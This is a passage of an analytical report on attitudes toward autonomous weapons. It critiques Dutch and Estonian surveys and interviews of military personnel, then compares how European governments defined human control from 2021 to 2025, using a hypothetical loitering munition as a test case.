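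A simpler explanation may be that respondents who agreed that an autonomous drone "decides independently" were only repeating the definition they had just read, in which the drone selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A soldier can believe that a thermostat switches on the heating independently without thinking that it has a mind. The scores also give little support to the idea that respondents thought the drone had a mind. The item statistics in the German edition of Verdiesen's thesis imply an average of about 40 out of 100 over all three versions, with 44 for independent thought and 37 for setting a goal. Respondents disagreed on the whole more than they agreed, even though two of the three versions described an autonomous drone.

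Agency is also the only measure on which Verdiesen separated soldiers from civilian staff. The two groups gave similar agency scores to the human-operated drone and the plain autonomous one, but soldiers attributed considerably more agency to the deliberating drone. She suggests that soldiers may have taken the description literally, or that the civilians were more sceptical because more of them had worked with AI, but she calls both explanations speculative. Because the groups differed here, the combined scores on the other measures may not reflect how the soldiers answered.

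The thesis links perceived agency to seven of the nine measures, all except blame and harm. Its account of anxiety is confusing, because Verdiesen reports a negative correlation but interprets it to mean that anxiety rises with perceived agency. The average scores in the table are safer to rely on. They show that anxiety was higher for both autonomous drones and that whether the drone deliberated made little difference.

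### What the scores reveal about acceptable autonomy

Respondents rated the autonomous drone 8 to 12 points lower on dignity than the human-operated one, and 14 to 19 points higher on anxiety. These scores do not show where respondents would draw a line on autonomous weapons, or whether they would draw one at all. The autonomous drone scored 67 on anxiety and 28 on dignity, but the human-operated drone scored only 36 on dignity, so on average respondents also disagreed that its actions respected human dignity. If a low dignity score meant that a weapon was unacceptable, respondents would have been rejecting a kind of drone that armed forces were already using.

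The versions also cover only the two ends of the five-level scale described earlier, with the human-operated drone at level 1 and the autonomous drones at level 5. No version had an operator who approved a target that the computer had found, or who watched and could call off the attack. The responses to these versions therefore don't show whether defence staff would have been comfortable with either arrangement.

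All the respondents judged a weapon that attacks people on a road with children nearby, about the hardest case for an autonomous weapon. Their answers cannot be applied to a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. They also knew that the strike had gone badly, and in the first pilot the deaths of bystanders had affected support far more than the type of weapon did. Verdiesen seems to have recognised the problem. For the technical part of the thesis, she proposed a new Moral Machine in which people would compare pairs of drone strikes that differ in a single respect, such as whether the strike takes place in a desert or a village, whether it is defensive or offensive, or whether it kills bystanders. This would come much closer to identifying the conditions under which people accept autonomy.

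"Worry" is also ambiguous. Verdiesen and colleagues concede that "in retrospect anxiety is an emotion instead of a moral value", and that they included it because they were curious how a future technology would compare with the current one. The concession matters more than they acknowledge, because an officer may worry that the drone will malfunction, that an enemy will hack it, or that a machine is killing people at all. Only the last is an objection in principle. Better engineering could in theory remove the other two, and an officer with those worries might welcome the weapon once it had been properly tested. Trust, confidence and expectations are similarly ambiguous, and are not really moral values either but mostly predictions about how the drone will perform. Verdiesen herself suggests that respondents may have preferred the human-operated drone because it was familiar, in which case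 the gap might shrink as autonomous drones became more common.

Dignity looks like a better measure of moral objection. Verdiesen thinks her result contradicts the philosopher Asa Kasher, who argues that respect for dignity depends on the intentions and decisions of the person operating a weapon, not on the nature of the weapon. In her view, the intentions and decisions were the same in all versions, so only the weapon can have made the difference. But they differed, because a person examined the vehicle and identified the driver in the human-operated version, and nobody did in the autonomous versions. Someone who agreed with Kasher could give the autonomous drone a lower score for that reason. In any case, a survey can only show what people associate with dignity, not what dignity requires.

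The statement about support comes closest to measuring whether staff found the weapon acceptable. They supported the autonomous drones less, which is probably the study's most relevant result. But a lower average does not show whether most of them opposed the autonomous drones or only liked them less than the other drones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, has more direct questions about whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable and whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. These questions measure opposition on principle, and are less suited to people whose answer depends on how well the weapon works or whether its use would be lawful.

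Both kinds of view appeared in the defence staff's written comments at the end of the survey. One respondent thought that a drone should never decide to engage without a human, because war is a social interaction between humans and a drone is "a mere instrument". Another was confident that drones would play a great role, but wanted a human to decide as long as no algorithm could estimate collateral damage well, and thought that the commander in the field should always have the last call. Both would presumably have given the autonomous drone a low score, but a sufficiently good algorithm might change only the second respondent's mind. Verdiesen does not say whether either was a soldier, and two comments cannot show how common such views were.

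Verdiesen wrote that the dignity result does not imply that military personnel disapprove of autonomous weapons or share the arguments of the experts who oppose them. She accepted that the sample was too small and too self-selected to represent the whole defence organisation. In the article, she and her co-authors added that they had not tested whether their questions measured the values properly and that the study reflected a Western view. They said it should count as exploratory until others had repeated it elsewhere.

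### Comparison with Dutch policy

Someone can accept a weapon under certain conditions but trust it less than the alternative. A respondent could therefore agree fully with the Dutch ministers' 2016 position, which remained in force, and still give the autonomous drone a worse score than the human-operated one.

In the scenario, the commander decides to deploy the drone, but the scenario leaves out nearly everything that ministers said should go into that decision. Respondents were not told whether the commander knew how the drone behaved near civilians, whether anyone had considered who might be on the road, or whether the drone had passed a weapon review, so they could not tell if it was under meaningful human control in the Dutch sense. A drone hunting for vehicles where children play would probably have failed the ministers' test, which they expected very few situations to pass. A respondent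 who disliked the drone may therefore have been agreeing with the government.

One result fits poorly with the policy. Staff gave lower dignity scores when the scenario had no operator, which is hard to explain if they thought a commander's order provided all the control an attack needed. Some may have thought that a person's involvement at the moment of attack mattered too, as PAX did but the ministers did not. A fall of 8 to 12 points is weak evidence for this, and doubts about the drone's competence could explain it equally well.

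Verdiesen limited the thesis to the stages of choosing and engaging a target, because she thought many of the ethical decisions were made at those stages. To learn whether defence staff agreed with the ministers, she would also have had to ask about planning and the decision to deploy, as she did in her later research on oversight.

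## Estonian officers and armed ground robots, 2021 to 2024

Researchers in Estonia asked officers about unmanned ground vehicles, which are robots on tracks or wheels that can carry supplies, cameras or a gun. Estonian forces were already trying these robots out, whereas Verdiesen's respondents judged a hypothetical drone strike. Captain Raido Saremat surveyed 344 officers and cadets in 2020 and published the results in *Tehnoloogia kasutamise kavatsust mõjutavate faktorite analüüs* (Saremat, 2021). Officers who thought the robots useful were more willing to use them, but Saremat did not ask about robots that choose their own targets. Janar Pekarev, a major at the Estonian Military Academy, and his colleagues interviewed 18 people in the summer of 2021. These interviewees did discuss robots that choose their own targets, and broadly agreed that a person must keep the final decision to kill.

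Both studies had links to iMUGS, a European project to design and test unmanned ground vehicles. According to Wagner's *Initial Overview of the Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (IMUGS) Project*, military institutions and technology companies from several countries set it up in 2020. The Academy studied its social, ethical and legal aspects, partly through Pekarev's interviews. Saremat also meant his survey to support the project. He was head of training and a tactical adviser at Milrem Robotics, an Estonian company that was bidding for the project with foreign partners and whose robot had been deployed with an infantry platoon in Mali. As a manufacturer, Milrem had an interest in what makes officers willing to use robots.

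### Whether the robots were armed

Before answering, every respondent read the same description of the robot. According to the description, the robot could follow a set route by itself, or a soldier could steer it by sight or through its cameras. It could run for at least 12 hours and find its way without satellite navigation. Users could mount weapons, observation equipment or sensors on it.

The robots could be armed, but the description mentioned autonomy only in driving. It left out how the robot would find a target and who would fire the gun. One questionnaire statement, that the respondent would use a robot to help increase a unit's firepower, concerned armed use fairly directly. But an officer could agree with it while picturing a machine gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control, which is level 1 on the five-level scale. The survey therefore measured willingness to use ground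 robots, some of them possibly armed, and cannot show whether officers accepted autonomous weapons.

The first limitation Saremat listed was that he had not asked about ethics, which he thought might become important particularly for armed or fully autonomous robots. He added that a commander who gives an order and a subordinate who carries it out may see the ethics differently, and that carrying supplies raises different ethical questions from using lethal force.

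### The technology acceptance model

The survey tested whether the technology acceptance model also applied to military robots. Fred Davis developed the model in the 1980s to predict whether people would use new computer programs at work. In the model, a person's intention to use a technology depends on whether they believe it will help with the task (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Outside factors, such as training or the machine's features, shape these beliefs, and the intention predicts actual use.

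Ease of use affects willingness to use a robot both directly and through perceived usefulness. A platoon commander who expects to spend half an hour getting a robot across a ditch may be put off by the trouble, and may also conclude that such a slow robot would do little for the platoon.

Saremat added perceived risk and a general tendency to trust technology, and recorded age, rank and experience. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (do not agree at all) to 7 (agree completely). He wrote six statements about willingness to use the robots, one for each main function of a fighting unit. Only three, on firepower, reconnaissance and manoeuvre, were statistically consistent enough to combine into one score. He dropped the other three, on supply, command and protection, though he noted that armies mostly used ground robots for supply.

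Saremat also dropped three of his six statements on risk. One was that using the robot may endanger human life. He suspected that respondents had read it differently, since the life in danger could be a comrade's, an enemy's or the operator's own. The three he kept were that using the robot is risky, that it is dangerous, and that it increases the danger to the whole unit. The resulting score probably reflects worry about one's own side more than about the people the robot might shoot.

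The table gives two figures for each factor. The correlation shows how closely the factor and willingness go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The direct effect comes from a statistical model that includes all the factors. A direct effect of 0.47 for usefulness means that willingness rises by 0.47 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) when usefulness rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

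| Factor | Example from the questionnaire | Correlation with willingness | Direct effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Robots would make units more effective | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ease of use | Learning to use a robot would be easy | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trust in technology | In general, I trust technology | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Risk | Using a robot is dangerous | −0.14 | None found |
| Age | Age in years | 0.23 | 0.22 |

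Usefulness had the largest effect on willingness. Trust's direct effect, shown in the last column, was small, but trust also affected willingness through the other beliefs. Officers who trusted technology rated the robots as more useful (an effect of 0.34), and usefulness in turn raised willingness (0.47). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.16, slightly larger than trust's direct effect. Risk had only a faint influence, which arose because officers who saw more risk also expected the robots to be somewhat harder to use.

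Together these factors accounted for 48% of the variation in respondents' willingness, or about 30% in a simpler regression on the same answers. Both analyses left more than half of the variation unexplained, and views on the ethics of armed robots could account for some of it.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because officers who already like robots may call them useful for that reason. Saremat recommended further research on this. He did not report average scores, so his figures show which officers were more willing than others but not whether most of them wanted the robots.

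Older officers were more willing than younger ones. Earlier studies of self-driving cars had found older people less willing, while research on officers had found senior ones more open to new technology. Saremat suggested that the negative link with age might be specific to cars. Age and rank were strongly correlated (0.80), but rank made no significant difference once he controlled for age. Earlier contact with unmanned systems also made no significant difference.

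### Sampling error and the half who did not answer

Saremat invited all 702 officers and cadets in the Land Forces, the General Staff and the Military Academy, and 344 of them (49%) answered. He considered this enough to generalise from. One of his results can be used to check how precise such a survey is: 175 respondents, or 51%, had come across an unmanned system before. If the 344 were a random sample from a very large population, the margin of error for a share of 50%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would be

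1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 344) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 points either way. But the target group was small, and nearly half of it answered, which leaves fewer people to be uncertain about. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √((702 − 344) / (702 − 1)), or about 0.71. The corrected margin is about 4 points. If all 702 had answered, it would be zero.

Both figures assume that the respondents were a random sample, but people chose whether to answer. Officers who had worked with robots may well have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. If only 35% of the 358 who did not answer had ever come across an unmanned system, the share in the whole group would be about 43%, 8 points below the survey's result and outside both margins. The true share could be as low as 25% if none of the 358 had, or as high as 76% if all of them had. A larger survey with the same kind of volunteers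 would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

About 57% of senior officers answered the survey, compared with 42% of cadets. Since older respondents were more willing to use robots, a simple average would slightly overstate the willingness of the whole group. A researcher could correct for that by giving the cadets' answers more weight, but weighting can't recover the views of officers who ignored the survey because they thought the robots were a waste of money.

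### Eighteen interviews

Pekarev described his interviews first in *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (Pekarev, 2023) and then in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024). The team chose the 18 interviewees deliberately rather than at random. They included 14 officers (from a second lieutenant to a lieutenant general), two non-commissioned officers and two civilian employees. Eight had some familiarity with operating ground robots, through training or because their units had used them. The other ten had no thorough understanding of robotics or AI.

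Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a list of 21 main questions, which the interviewees had not seen beforehand. Pekarev, who had served as a commander and as a legal adviser at headquarters, concentrated on how much autonomy weapons should have, who is accountable for an algorithm's decision, and whether a ban was feasible. The interviewers left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined to avoid steering the answers, and encouraged interviewees to treat the two words as synonyms. This makes some answers hard to interpret, because a truck that drives itself and a gun that picks its own targets could both count as autonomous.

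Pekarev sorted the answers into themes, starting with those he had found in 41 academic articles and adding new ones as they came up. He also used software to measure which words occurred together in the transcripts. The correlation between "commander" and "command" was 0.67, which is unsurprising and does not show what anyone thought about command. His written summaries are more informative, but they mostly describe opinions as shared or nearly unanimous without giving counts.

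### What the interviewees would not delegate

Pekarev describes the interviewees as nearly unanimous in doubting that a machine could tell whom it was allowed to attack. They thought this would be hardest in towns, where fighters mix with civilians, and some pointed out that even face paint could defeat facial recognition. The counter-argument was that soldiers also make mistakes when they are tired or frightened, and that a machine might notice something odd that they had missed. But an interviewee who accepted this could still want a person to make the decision.

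The interviewees thought a robot might be better than soldiers at securing a position, but they did not think anyone could reduce the decision to use minimal force to simple rules. Such decisions depend on the situation, and a commander often has to make them quickly and with incomplete information. The interviewees believed that even experienced commanders struggled with these decisions and that a program could not yet make them.

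The interviewees objected to handing life-and-death decisions to machines. Pekarev's account supports the conclusion that they wanted some form of human control over lethal force, but it does not establish whether they would have accepted a supervised weapon at level 4, which fires unless its operator stops it.

Most of the officers' reasons were practical. They thought that ethical categories applied to people and not to machines, and that war tends to override morality because the aim is to defeat the enemy. Pekarev was struck by how little military ethics featured in the interviews, and admitted that his questions might not have encouraged the officers to think about it more deeply. Verdiesen had found lower dignity scores for autonomous drones among Dutch defence staff, but she had given them a statement about dignity to respond to. The Estonian interviews suggest that officers may not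 raise dignity unprompted, though 18 interviews in another country are not a proper test of this.

Many officers, especially senior ones, were sceptical of the robots themselves, while those with hands-on experience were more hopeful. Saremat's survey had found that older officers were more willing to use ground robots and that experience had no significant effect. These results may not conflict, since an officer can be happy to send a robot ahead on reconnaissance and still distrust one that selects targets. If they do conflict, the survey's 344 answers are better evidence than these 18 about which groups were keener on ground robots, but it provides no evidence about autonomous targeting.

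### Command and responsibility

Some interviewees thought machines would be easier to command than soldiers, because they feel no fear and need no motivation. But a headquarters would need extra technicians to explain what the systems were doing and extra lawyers to advise on whether it was legal. Interviewees expected the extra staff to slow decisions and make the command post easier for an enemy to find.

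Interviewees also described a problem that had hardly come up in the Dutch debate. A robot may report a military target that soldiers in the same place cannot confirm, or fail to detect one that they can see. The commander then has to decide which to believe, probably in a hurry. Requiring a human to approve the attack does not help, because the human may have no good way of checking the robot's report. Interviewees wanted procedures for such disagreements. They also doubted that users could train a robot to follow the rules of engagement, particularly in a coalition where each country has its own legal reservations.

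Interviewees largely agreed that the commander who orders the use of the weapon should answer for the result, not the programmer, the manufacturer or the soldier who carries out the order. They conceded that criminal intent could be hard to prove if the machine had behaved unpredictably, and they wanted rules set in advance to prevent a gap in accountability.

Pekarev's own solution is that commanders who choose such a hazardous weapon accept its results, including unlawful ones they did not intend or foresee. In the same passage, he argues that a court should dismiss the charges if a commander lacked intent, knowledge or control over the outcome. These claims are consistent only if knowingly taking the risk counts as a form of knowledge, which is close to the Dutch advisers' point about recklessness.

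The interviewees' views on responsibility and delegation conflict somewhat. A commander can take responsibility for a robot by ordering its use an hour before it fires, much as Dutch ministers proposed in 2016. But that order is not enough if a person must also decide on each use of lethal force. The interviewees seem to have wanted both a responsible commander and a human decision each time, so the commander would have to keep a working link to the robot throughout the mission.

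### Estonian policy and the Russian threat

Tõnis Idarand, who had worked for the Estonian foreign ministry since 1993 before joining a research centre in Tallinn, described the government's position in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023). Estonia considered existing international law sufficient and was prepared to add non-binding measures if necessary, while some 30 other states wanted a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. Estonia had also joined the consensus in Geneva on guiding principles under which humans remain responsible for a weapon throughout its life and its use stays within a human chain of command. States had not agreed how to put these principles into practice.

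Estonia preferred to look at the quality of human involvement and at which functions people hand over to the weapon, above all selecting and engaging targets, rather than adopt a technical definition that new inventions would soon make obsolete. Idarand notes that autonomy in navigation matters less under this approach. The robots in Saremat's survey would therefore have raised few concerns, because they only drove autonomously.

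The interviewees agreed with their government that responsibility belongs in the chain of command. They seem to have been keener on regulation than the government, which accepted the need for human control but saw no need for new binding law. Pekarev reports that they thought a complete ban unlikely and disagreed about whether one would be desirable, but wanted politicians, industry and researchers to agree on a framework of rules without delay. In this they resembled the 53 members of the public in Pekarev's focus groups.

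Idarand, giving his own view, is cautious about strict rules. He argues that in democracies, public disapproval and campaigns against autonomous weapons have already affected the political, legal and economic conditions for military innovation. He says this could cause serious security problems if it lets "less democratic and responsible adversaries" get ahead. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and borders Russia, which is presumably the adversary that matters most to it. Estonia also has a commercial interest, since its companies make ground robots, loitering munitions and swarm technology, and could lose partners under an international ban.

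The argument assumes that Russia would ignore rules that Estonia obeyed and that the forbidden weapons would make a real difference in a war. The interviews give some reason to doubt the second assumption, at least for the robots of 2021. Interviewees wanted the army to buy conventional equipment before expensive high-tech systems. They expected unmanned systems to need more people, which undermines the hope that robots could make up for a small army's lack of soldiers. Estonia also relies heavily on reservists, who would have little time to learn to use such systems. If these officers were right, a strict rule would have done little to weaken Estonia's defence at the time.

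They were less dismissive of the future, and some expected armies to compete increasingly through algorithms designed to deceive and outmanoeuvre the enemy's algorithms. This supports Idarand's worry, because a country that had given up such systems might struggle to catch up.

The effect of a rule would also depend on what it forbids. A ban on weapons that select human targets would not affect a robot that carries ammunition. A requirement for human approval of every attack would limit an army more, because an enemy could stop an armed robot from firing by jamming its radio link. The hardest choice for a small army facing Russia is probably whether to let the robot keep firing when the link is jammed. Saremat's questionnaire did not include this question, and Pekarev's account of the interviews does not record an answer to it.

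Both studies also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while Idarand wrote a year after it. Pekarev warned that opinions might have changed by the time he finished his dissertation in 2024, when drones had become an ordinary part of the war.

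## How European governments restated their rules, 2021 to 2025

When Pekarev interviewed the Estonian officers in the summer of 2021, several European governments were about to restate their positions on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2025 the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, France and Norway had all insisted on human control, but none had clearly required a person to approve each attack. They disagreed more about the law. Germany, France and Norway wanted to negotiate a new international instrument. The Netherlands wanted an explicit ban that would mostly spell out existing law, and Britain thought existing law was enough.

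### The Dutch call for a ban

AIV/CAVV updated their 2015 report in December 2021, at the Dutch government's request. In the biggest change, they urged the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons through an additional protocol to the CCW. In 2015 they had expected no such weapons for decades, but the update pointed to the many states and armed groups working on AI-controlled weapons. They also wanted the Dutch armed forces to buy semi-autonomous weapons, provided that states regulated these weapons and people kept meaningful control of them.

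It is hard to tell which weapons the ban would cover. AIV/CAVV put fully autonomous weapons at level 5 of the autonomy scale, where no human is involved after activation. They held that people have no meaningful control at this level and that existing law therefore already prohibits such weapons. The Harpy closely fits level 5, yet they listed it as semi-autonomous. They took that category from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which reserved it for weapons that cannot change their programmed criteria and cannot start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy keeps to its programmed criteria, but it meets the second condition only if launching it counts as human intervention.

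In other passages, AIV/CAVV describe a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns its own rules. Under that definition, the ban would cover weapons that nobody is known to have fielded. If the ban instead covers every weapon that nobody can call off, it includes some that armies already have.

The ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), adopted the recommendation in full that June. They noted that too broad a definition would include the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which they considered vital to national security, and that too narrow a definition would have no practical effect. They proposed to separate weapons that forces can use under existing law from those they cannot, but did not say which group a Harpy would belong to. They also wanted every state developing autonomous weapons to join the ban, and they wanted to keep the right to study fully autonomous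 weapons that an enemy might use.

This was still a change of position. The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to a group of countries that wanted to clarify the law but were unwilling to support a ban.

Hoekstra and Ollongren agreed with their advisers that human control concerns "the role of human judgment in the deployment of weapon systems", because humanitarian law places its duties on the individuals who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. They called the advisers' criteria (the target, the duration, the area, the circumstances and how well the operator can work with the machine) a good basis for regulation. But they refused to endorse a definition of meaningful human control, because a missile on the open sea requires a different degree of control than a weapon used in chaotic fighting in a crowded city.

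AIV/CAVV had asked more specifically whether a person must explicitly permit an attack or only be able to block it, but neither the advisers nor the ministers answered that question. The advisers did want operators to be able to watch a weapon remotely and intervene, especially if it might kill people. This went further than the 2016 position, which did not require anyone to be able to intervene after deployment.

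The advisers also suggested that the state should pay for damage caused by technical failures even when nobody was at fault. Victims could then claim compensation even if the commander and operator had both done their jobs properly. The ministers noted that no such rule existed in this field and promised only to explore the idea.

### Context-appropriate human involvement in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence published its new policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), in the same month. The policy required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that requiring live supervision might be harmful, since a ship may need defences that detect a hypersonic missile and open fire faster than a person could react.

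A few years earlier, Lord Astor had told parliament that a human authorised every weapon release. Under the 2022 policy, the person who sets a weapon's limits may never see the target. But the policy became stricter in one way, because its requirement applied to any weapon that selects and attacks targets, including the Harpy, which the old British definition classed as automated. This partly answered the complaint that British policy covered only machines nobody had built.

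The ministry repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a comparison of European positions published by the Lieber Institute, the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako reports that Britain defines such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. If setting limits in advance can count as involvement, the promise excludes very little, because somebody always sets limits, as Article 36 had pointed out in 2013.

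The ministry included frontline personnel in the interviews and workshops it used to develop its general ethical principles for AI. A panel of outside experts and senior officials also advised on those principles, but was not involved in the policy on autonomous weapons.

A House of Lords committee heard from British officers, academics and campaigners, and published its report in December 2023. It recommended that the government define a fully autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by itself once an operator has activated it. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government refused to adopt this or any other definition. One reason it gave was that participants in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it considered a threat to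 British defence while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

Its other, better reason was that the proposed definition described what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users placed on it, and so might cover a weapon that never acted autonomously in practice. The Goalkeeper gun, for example, can either wait for approval or fire by itself. But a definition could also describe the setting a crew chooses for the gun, so this is more an objection to the committee's wording than to definitions in general.

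The government listed controls it would apply throughout a weapon's life instead of giving a definition. Before use, these include testing, legal review and training. During use, staff follow the targeting process, set the weapon's limits and monitor its performance. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the system. The government agreed that personnel need proper training before they operate or command an autonomous weapon, though an operator would not need a software engineer's technical knowledge. It was considering licences for operators, with regular recertification.

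The UK Ministry of Defence put these commitments into a directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which applies to all its staff who develop or use AI. The ministry had issued the directive internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024). It published the text that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

An officer who looks up a particular weapon in JSP 936 will not find out whether it is acceptable. The ministry refused to list permitted and forbidden systems, on the ground that compliance depends on how a system does something and not on what it does. It expected that developers could modify almost any concept until people had meaningful control of it. The directive mostly contains procedures:

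- Teams must take legal advice at the start of a project.
- Those who own the risk must judge whether the evidence of a system's reliability justifies the reliance that users will place on it.
- If that evidence is uncertain, they must tell the people who operate the system.
- Teams that buy civilian robots must test how far performance drops under military conditions.

If a project can't meet a requirement, staff may adapt the requirement as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry admitted that many of the supporting tools were unfinished and that the directive was in many ways an "ideal end state".

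The directive also keeps something close to the old British definition. It describes an autonomous system as one that acts on high-level goals and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, whereas an automated system only carries out pre-programmed actions. A British officer who learned the term from JSP 936 may therefore still call a Harpy automated, even though the 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement for it.

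### Prohibition and regulation

Germany and France have promoted the two-tier approach since 2021. Under it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. The prohibited group includes weapons that operate completely outside human control and outside a responsible chain of command.

France gave the fullest account of its position, in a reply that the United Nations published in July 2024. France would prohibit weapons that operate outside human control, are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or have effects that people cannot limit, anticipate or control. It would regulate "partially" autonomous weapons, which commanders can assign to identify, select and engage targets within a set framework.

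France calls the standard "sufficient human control". People must make informed decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that its use is lawful. These requirements resemble the components that the Dutch advisers adopted in 2015, but France added more specific duties, to the extent that humanitarian law requires them. People must be able to predict and explain the weapon's behaviour, monitor its reliability while it is deployed, and approve any substantial change to its mission. They must also limit the mission by time, space and objective.

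Germany's position sounds stricter. According to Mako, Germany holds that humans must make life-and-death decisions and that existing humanitarian law requires human control. It distinguishes control in design from control in use, and accepts that the level of control depends on the weapon and the situation. Germany (2024) told the other parties to the CCW that it would keep working towards an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and towards regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. These positions are consistent, because a government can think the law already requires human control and still want a treaty that makes this explicit, particularly if other governments deny it.

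Norway's position on lethal autonomous weapons is harder to determine, because its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025) was about other military AI. In it, the government wrote that "meaningful human control must be ensured" and gave concrete requirements for the user interface, which has to make it possible to notice unintended consequences and to correct a system that behaves in an unintended way. Norway's clearest commitment on lethal autonomous weapons is the joint statement of September 2025, which it helped to draft.

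The table compares the five positions.

| Country | Standard of control | Would prohibit | Would regulate | New instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Human judgment in deployment | Fully autonomous weapons | Partially autonomous weapons, by target, time, area and circumstances | Existing law made more specific, for example in a CCW protocol |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Nothing beyond what it thinks the law already forbids | All AI weapons, through national controls | Not needed |
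| Germany | Humans decide over life and death | Fully autonomous weapons | Weapons with autonomous functions | Wanted, with a legally binding prohibition |
| France | Sufficient human control | Weapons outside human control and others that cannot comply with the law | Partially autonomous weapons | Wanted, as a CCW protocol |
| Norway | Meaningful human control (stated for other military AI) | Some types, under the joint statement | Other types, under the joint statement | Negotiations wanted, legal form left open |

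Britain was less isolated than it appears in the last column. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles intended to prevent weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law. It therefore accepted that some autonomous weapons are unlawful, but wanted states to agree on how existing law applies to them before considering any new law.

The prohibitions on weapons that operate "completely" outside human control cover few weapons, because an army normally chooses where to launch a weapon and what kind of target to attack. France's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate could affect more of them, since it depends on how the software performs. The Dutch ban could too, if it covers level 5. Otherwise, regulation would set most of the practical limits on officers.

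### The joint statement of September 2025

The CCW experts had a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026 without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered on behalf of 39 states, declared the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 39 included France, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Finland, but not Britain, the Netherlands or Estonia. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement in November on behalf of 42 states.

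Mako describes the statement as a call for a legally binding instrument, but its signatories asked only for "an instrument". That wording left room for governments such as Finland's, which had told the United Nations that it would accept either a legally or a politically binding one. The signatories also endorsed the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This language included half of Britain's phrase, although Britain declined to join the statement.

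Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain had repeatedly named the CCW as its preferred forum and had then failed to support negotiations there. The Dutch absence may mean less, because the chairman who put forward the draft, Robert in den Bosch, was Dutch (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details*, 2025), and his government may not have wanted to endorse his text. The experts adopted a weaker version in 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

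### A loitering munition that searches for vehicles

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition over 25 square kilometres of farmland for half an hour. It circles like the Harpy but searches for armoured vehicles instead of radars. Its software compares its camera images with the vehicles it was trained on, and the munition dives when it finds a match. An operator can watch the images and call off the dive as long as the radio link works.

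Before the launch, the five governments would expect fairly similar things of the commander. The commander has to know what the munition will attack, how reliably it recognises its targets, and who else might be driving through the area. Under the French formula, the commander must also set the boundaries, the time limit and the objective. The Dutch advisers would want a small area and a short flight, with a munition that deactivates itself if it exceeds either limit. British staff applying JSP 936 would need evidence that the software works in that day's conditions, which they might lack if the developers had tested it only in summer and the fields are now covered in snow. If the area contained a busy town, the Dutch and British governments would expect tighter control.

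The formulas differ more over what the operator must do once the munition is in the air. British policy allows the operator to do nothing if the limits set beforehand were adequate. The Dutch advisers would want the operator to watch and be able to intervene, because there are probably people in the vehicles. Under the French formula, someone must be able to monitor the munition's reliability and must approve a substantial change of mission, such as moving the search to the next valley. If Norway applied its general principle to weapons, the operator would need to be able to notice that the munition had mistaken a combine harvester for a tank, and to stop it.

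Germany's formula is the hardest to apply. If humans must make the decision over life and death, the operator may have to approve every dive, which would keep the munition at level 3. But the commander arguably made that decision by ordering the launch, especially if only enemy vehicles were likely to be in the area. Germany accepts that the level of control depends on the situation, so its formula does not rule out this looser reading.

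Now suppose that the enemy jams the radio link after ten minutes. The munition can break off the mission or continue alone, a choice on which the Estonian studies had not recorded officers' views. A British commander could let it continue if the limits were tight enough. A Dutch commander would get conflicting guidance from AIV/CAVV. A munition that continues alone has moved to level 5, where they see no meaningful control, but it also behaves much like the Harpy, which they call semi-autonomous. Under the French formula, it is a problem that the operator can no longer monitor the munition, though a lawyer might reply that humanitarian law doesn't require monitoring in an area without civilians. Norway's principle, if it applied, would favour breaking off, because nobody could correct a mistake.

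Finland came closest to answering directly. It told the United Nations that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", as long as users have ensured compliance with humanitarian law by other means. It also insisted on limits on where and when the weapon could operate, and on assurance that it would behave predictably. Under this position, a Finnish commander could probably let the munition continue over empty farmland.

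An officer who insisted on approving every dive would be asking for more than any of the five governments clearly requires. British policy could support an officer who let the munition continue after the link failed. For positions between these two, it is often hard to tell whether an officer disagrees with the government, because the government has not said what it would do.

### Are the formulas too elastic?

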